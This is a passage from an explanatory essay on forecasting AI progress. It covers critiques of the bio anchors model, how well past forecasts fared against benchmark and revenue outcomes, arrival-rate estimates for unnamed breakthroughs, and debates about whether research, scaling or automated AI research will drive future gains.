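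Yudkowsky also objects that such a model gives whatever answer its user already believes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, recalls changing the model's inputs to ones he found more plausible and getting a date of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked what the model contributed if it could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with it had changed his intuitions. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo's main improvement was to discard the biological comparisons and use his own estimate of the compute required. An error in that estimate would make the date wrong even if the rate of algorithmic progress were right.

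### Forecasts since reasoning models

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores more recent forecasts, including his own, made once people knew about reasoning models. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

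Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is more favourable to the forecasters. It covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. The table compares their median forecasts with forecasts in Todd's review.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
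| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters, per Todd) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath (survey) | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (survey) | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems (survey) | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
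| Cybench, computer security (survey) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (survey) | $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion a year |

Half of the survey respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what most experts believed. Many also had a useful clue, since o3 had just raised FrontierMath scores from 2% to 24%. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 than the survey respondents had predicted for the end of 2025, even though he was more optimistic than most members of another forecasting panel.

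Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to its old pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Other forecasters did worse on discoveries in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and he reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

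### Allowing for breakthroughs nobody can name

Forecasters can allow for unknown inventions without describing them. The simplest way is to estimate an arrival rate. If breakthroughs arrive at random and independently, at an average of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose there were four breakthroughs in the ten years to 2024: the Transformer, learning from human feedback, instruction tuning and reasoning training. The rate λ is then 0.4 a year, or 1.2 expected breakthroughs in three years. The chance of at least one in those three years is 1 − *e*^(−1.2), or about 70%.

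Four events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.11 to 1.02 a year, so the chance of at least one breakthrough in the next three years could be anywhere from 28% to 95%. The choice of dates also inflates the estimate, because the ten years end with the arrival of reasoning models. Leaving out the final event is a standard correction for this, and it lowers the chance to 59%. The inventions also weren't independent, since instruction tuning and reasoning training worked best on large pre-trained Transformers.

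The definition of a breakthrough matters even more.

| What counts as a breakthrough | Number in ten years | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| A new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected | 0 | Between 0% and 59% |
| A kink in a major trend, as Alexander counts them | 1 | 26% |
| A large gain in training efficiency (the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling) | 2 | 45% |
| The original four, with instruction tuning and human feedback as one | 3 | 59% |
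| The original four | 4 | 70% |
| Any published improvement to language models | Over 40 | Over 99.9% |

Alexander finds only two kinks in the history of AI, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and one in 2024, with reasoning models. Only the second falls within the ten years. The row for training efficiency follows *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which leaves out human feedback and reasoning. A count of zero new paradigms in ten years can't rule out a rate of 0.3 a year, which would give about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time and a 59% chance of at least one in the next three years. AI Impacts' much stricter definition of a large discontinuity would also give a count of zero for these inventions.

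A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a breakthrough needs to specify what counts as one. That probability doesn't measure how large the next invention's gain will be, and rare large gains account for much of the uncertainty in total progress. Forecasters who use an arrival rate should also avoid counting the same progress twice. A yearly efficiency rate measured over a period that includes the Transformer already includes an allowance for inventions like it, so adding them separately would double count them.

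Another method is to widen the range of possible rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using fixed values instead of distributions that change over time. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model only partly addresses this, because its rate varies between simulations but stays constant within each one.

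A forecast can include a chance that the rate of progress itself will change. Suppose that inventions that permanently double the pace arrive at random, at an average of one every ten years, and that only the first one counts. The chance of at least one within five years is 39%. Because that is less than half, the median forecast is still five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The average rises to 6.1 years' worth, and the maximum to ten. A forecaster who reports only the median would therefore leave out most of the effect of including a possible change in rate.

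Todd faced a similar problem in early 2025. Epoch AI's later figures put the two trends at about 6 and 14 index points a year. Over two years, those rates give gains of 12 and 28 points. A narrow range around the midpoint of 20, such as 16 to 24, would have missed both outcomes he considered likely. A better forecast would have given each trend a probability and updated them as new models came out.

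### Research, scaling and automated research

Past arrival rates are useful only if the next few years resemble the past. Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, thinks new ideas are about to matter more. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research was beginning. He expected a further 100-fold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do, because models still generalise poorly. He later said that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

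Sutskever wouldn't say what he thought it was. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to develop ideas it hasn't disclosed. Companies that have spent far more on data centres have an interest in the opposite view.

The case for known methods has held up well since then. In March 2025 Todd argued that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for running AI agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. They have so far, and the gains have come faster than he expected. This doesn't refute Sutskever, since developers haven't yet tried the 100-fold increase he discussed. The two views also overlap more than they seem to. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so research may already determine how fast capabilities grow, even if most of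 it improves methods that developers already have.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects a new paradigm to replace language models. He describes a long-running disagreement about how quickly researchers find the most efficient way to do something new. One school, which he loosely associates with Christiano, holds that researchers soon get close to the limit set by their data and hardware. The other holds that there are still improvements to find that would take thousands of person-years of work and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the small gains since the Transformer favour the first school, though he calls the evidence weak.

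Byrnes expects a new paradigm to need little compute and not to depend on training data for its abilities. If he is right, researchers could test and improve it quickly, and it could realise most of its potential soon after its discovery. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress for language models would then be almost no help in forecasting it.

AI systems that do research could also change how often breakthroughs arrive. *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post on the newsletter Interconnects, argues that these systems will mainly speed up trial and error on narrow measures such as loss, and are unlikely to produce ideas such as training GPT-3 or scaling up reinforcement learning for o1. One of its examples is Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe whose developers found that a small set of artificial instruction-following data also improved mathematics and reasoning. The post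 calls this a lucky find that they could not have reached by optimising a score.

Some of the post's other expectations now look wrong. It predicted no obvious acceleration in AI, but METR found one at Anthropic and now attributes most of it to AI assistance. The post also pointed to AI's failure to make discoveries, but Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Even so, nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction deserves two years of work, the way a mathematician or a computer can check a proof. The post's distinction between refining methods and choosing new directions may therefore still be sound.

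If AI systems doubled the rate of breakthroughs from 0.4 to 0.8 a year, the chance of at least one in three years would rise from 70% to 91%. If they sped up only small refinements, the chance would stay at 70%, and total progress would become faster and steadier. The Interconnects post cites an argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. If that halved the rate from 0.4 to 0.2 a year, the chance would fall to 45%.
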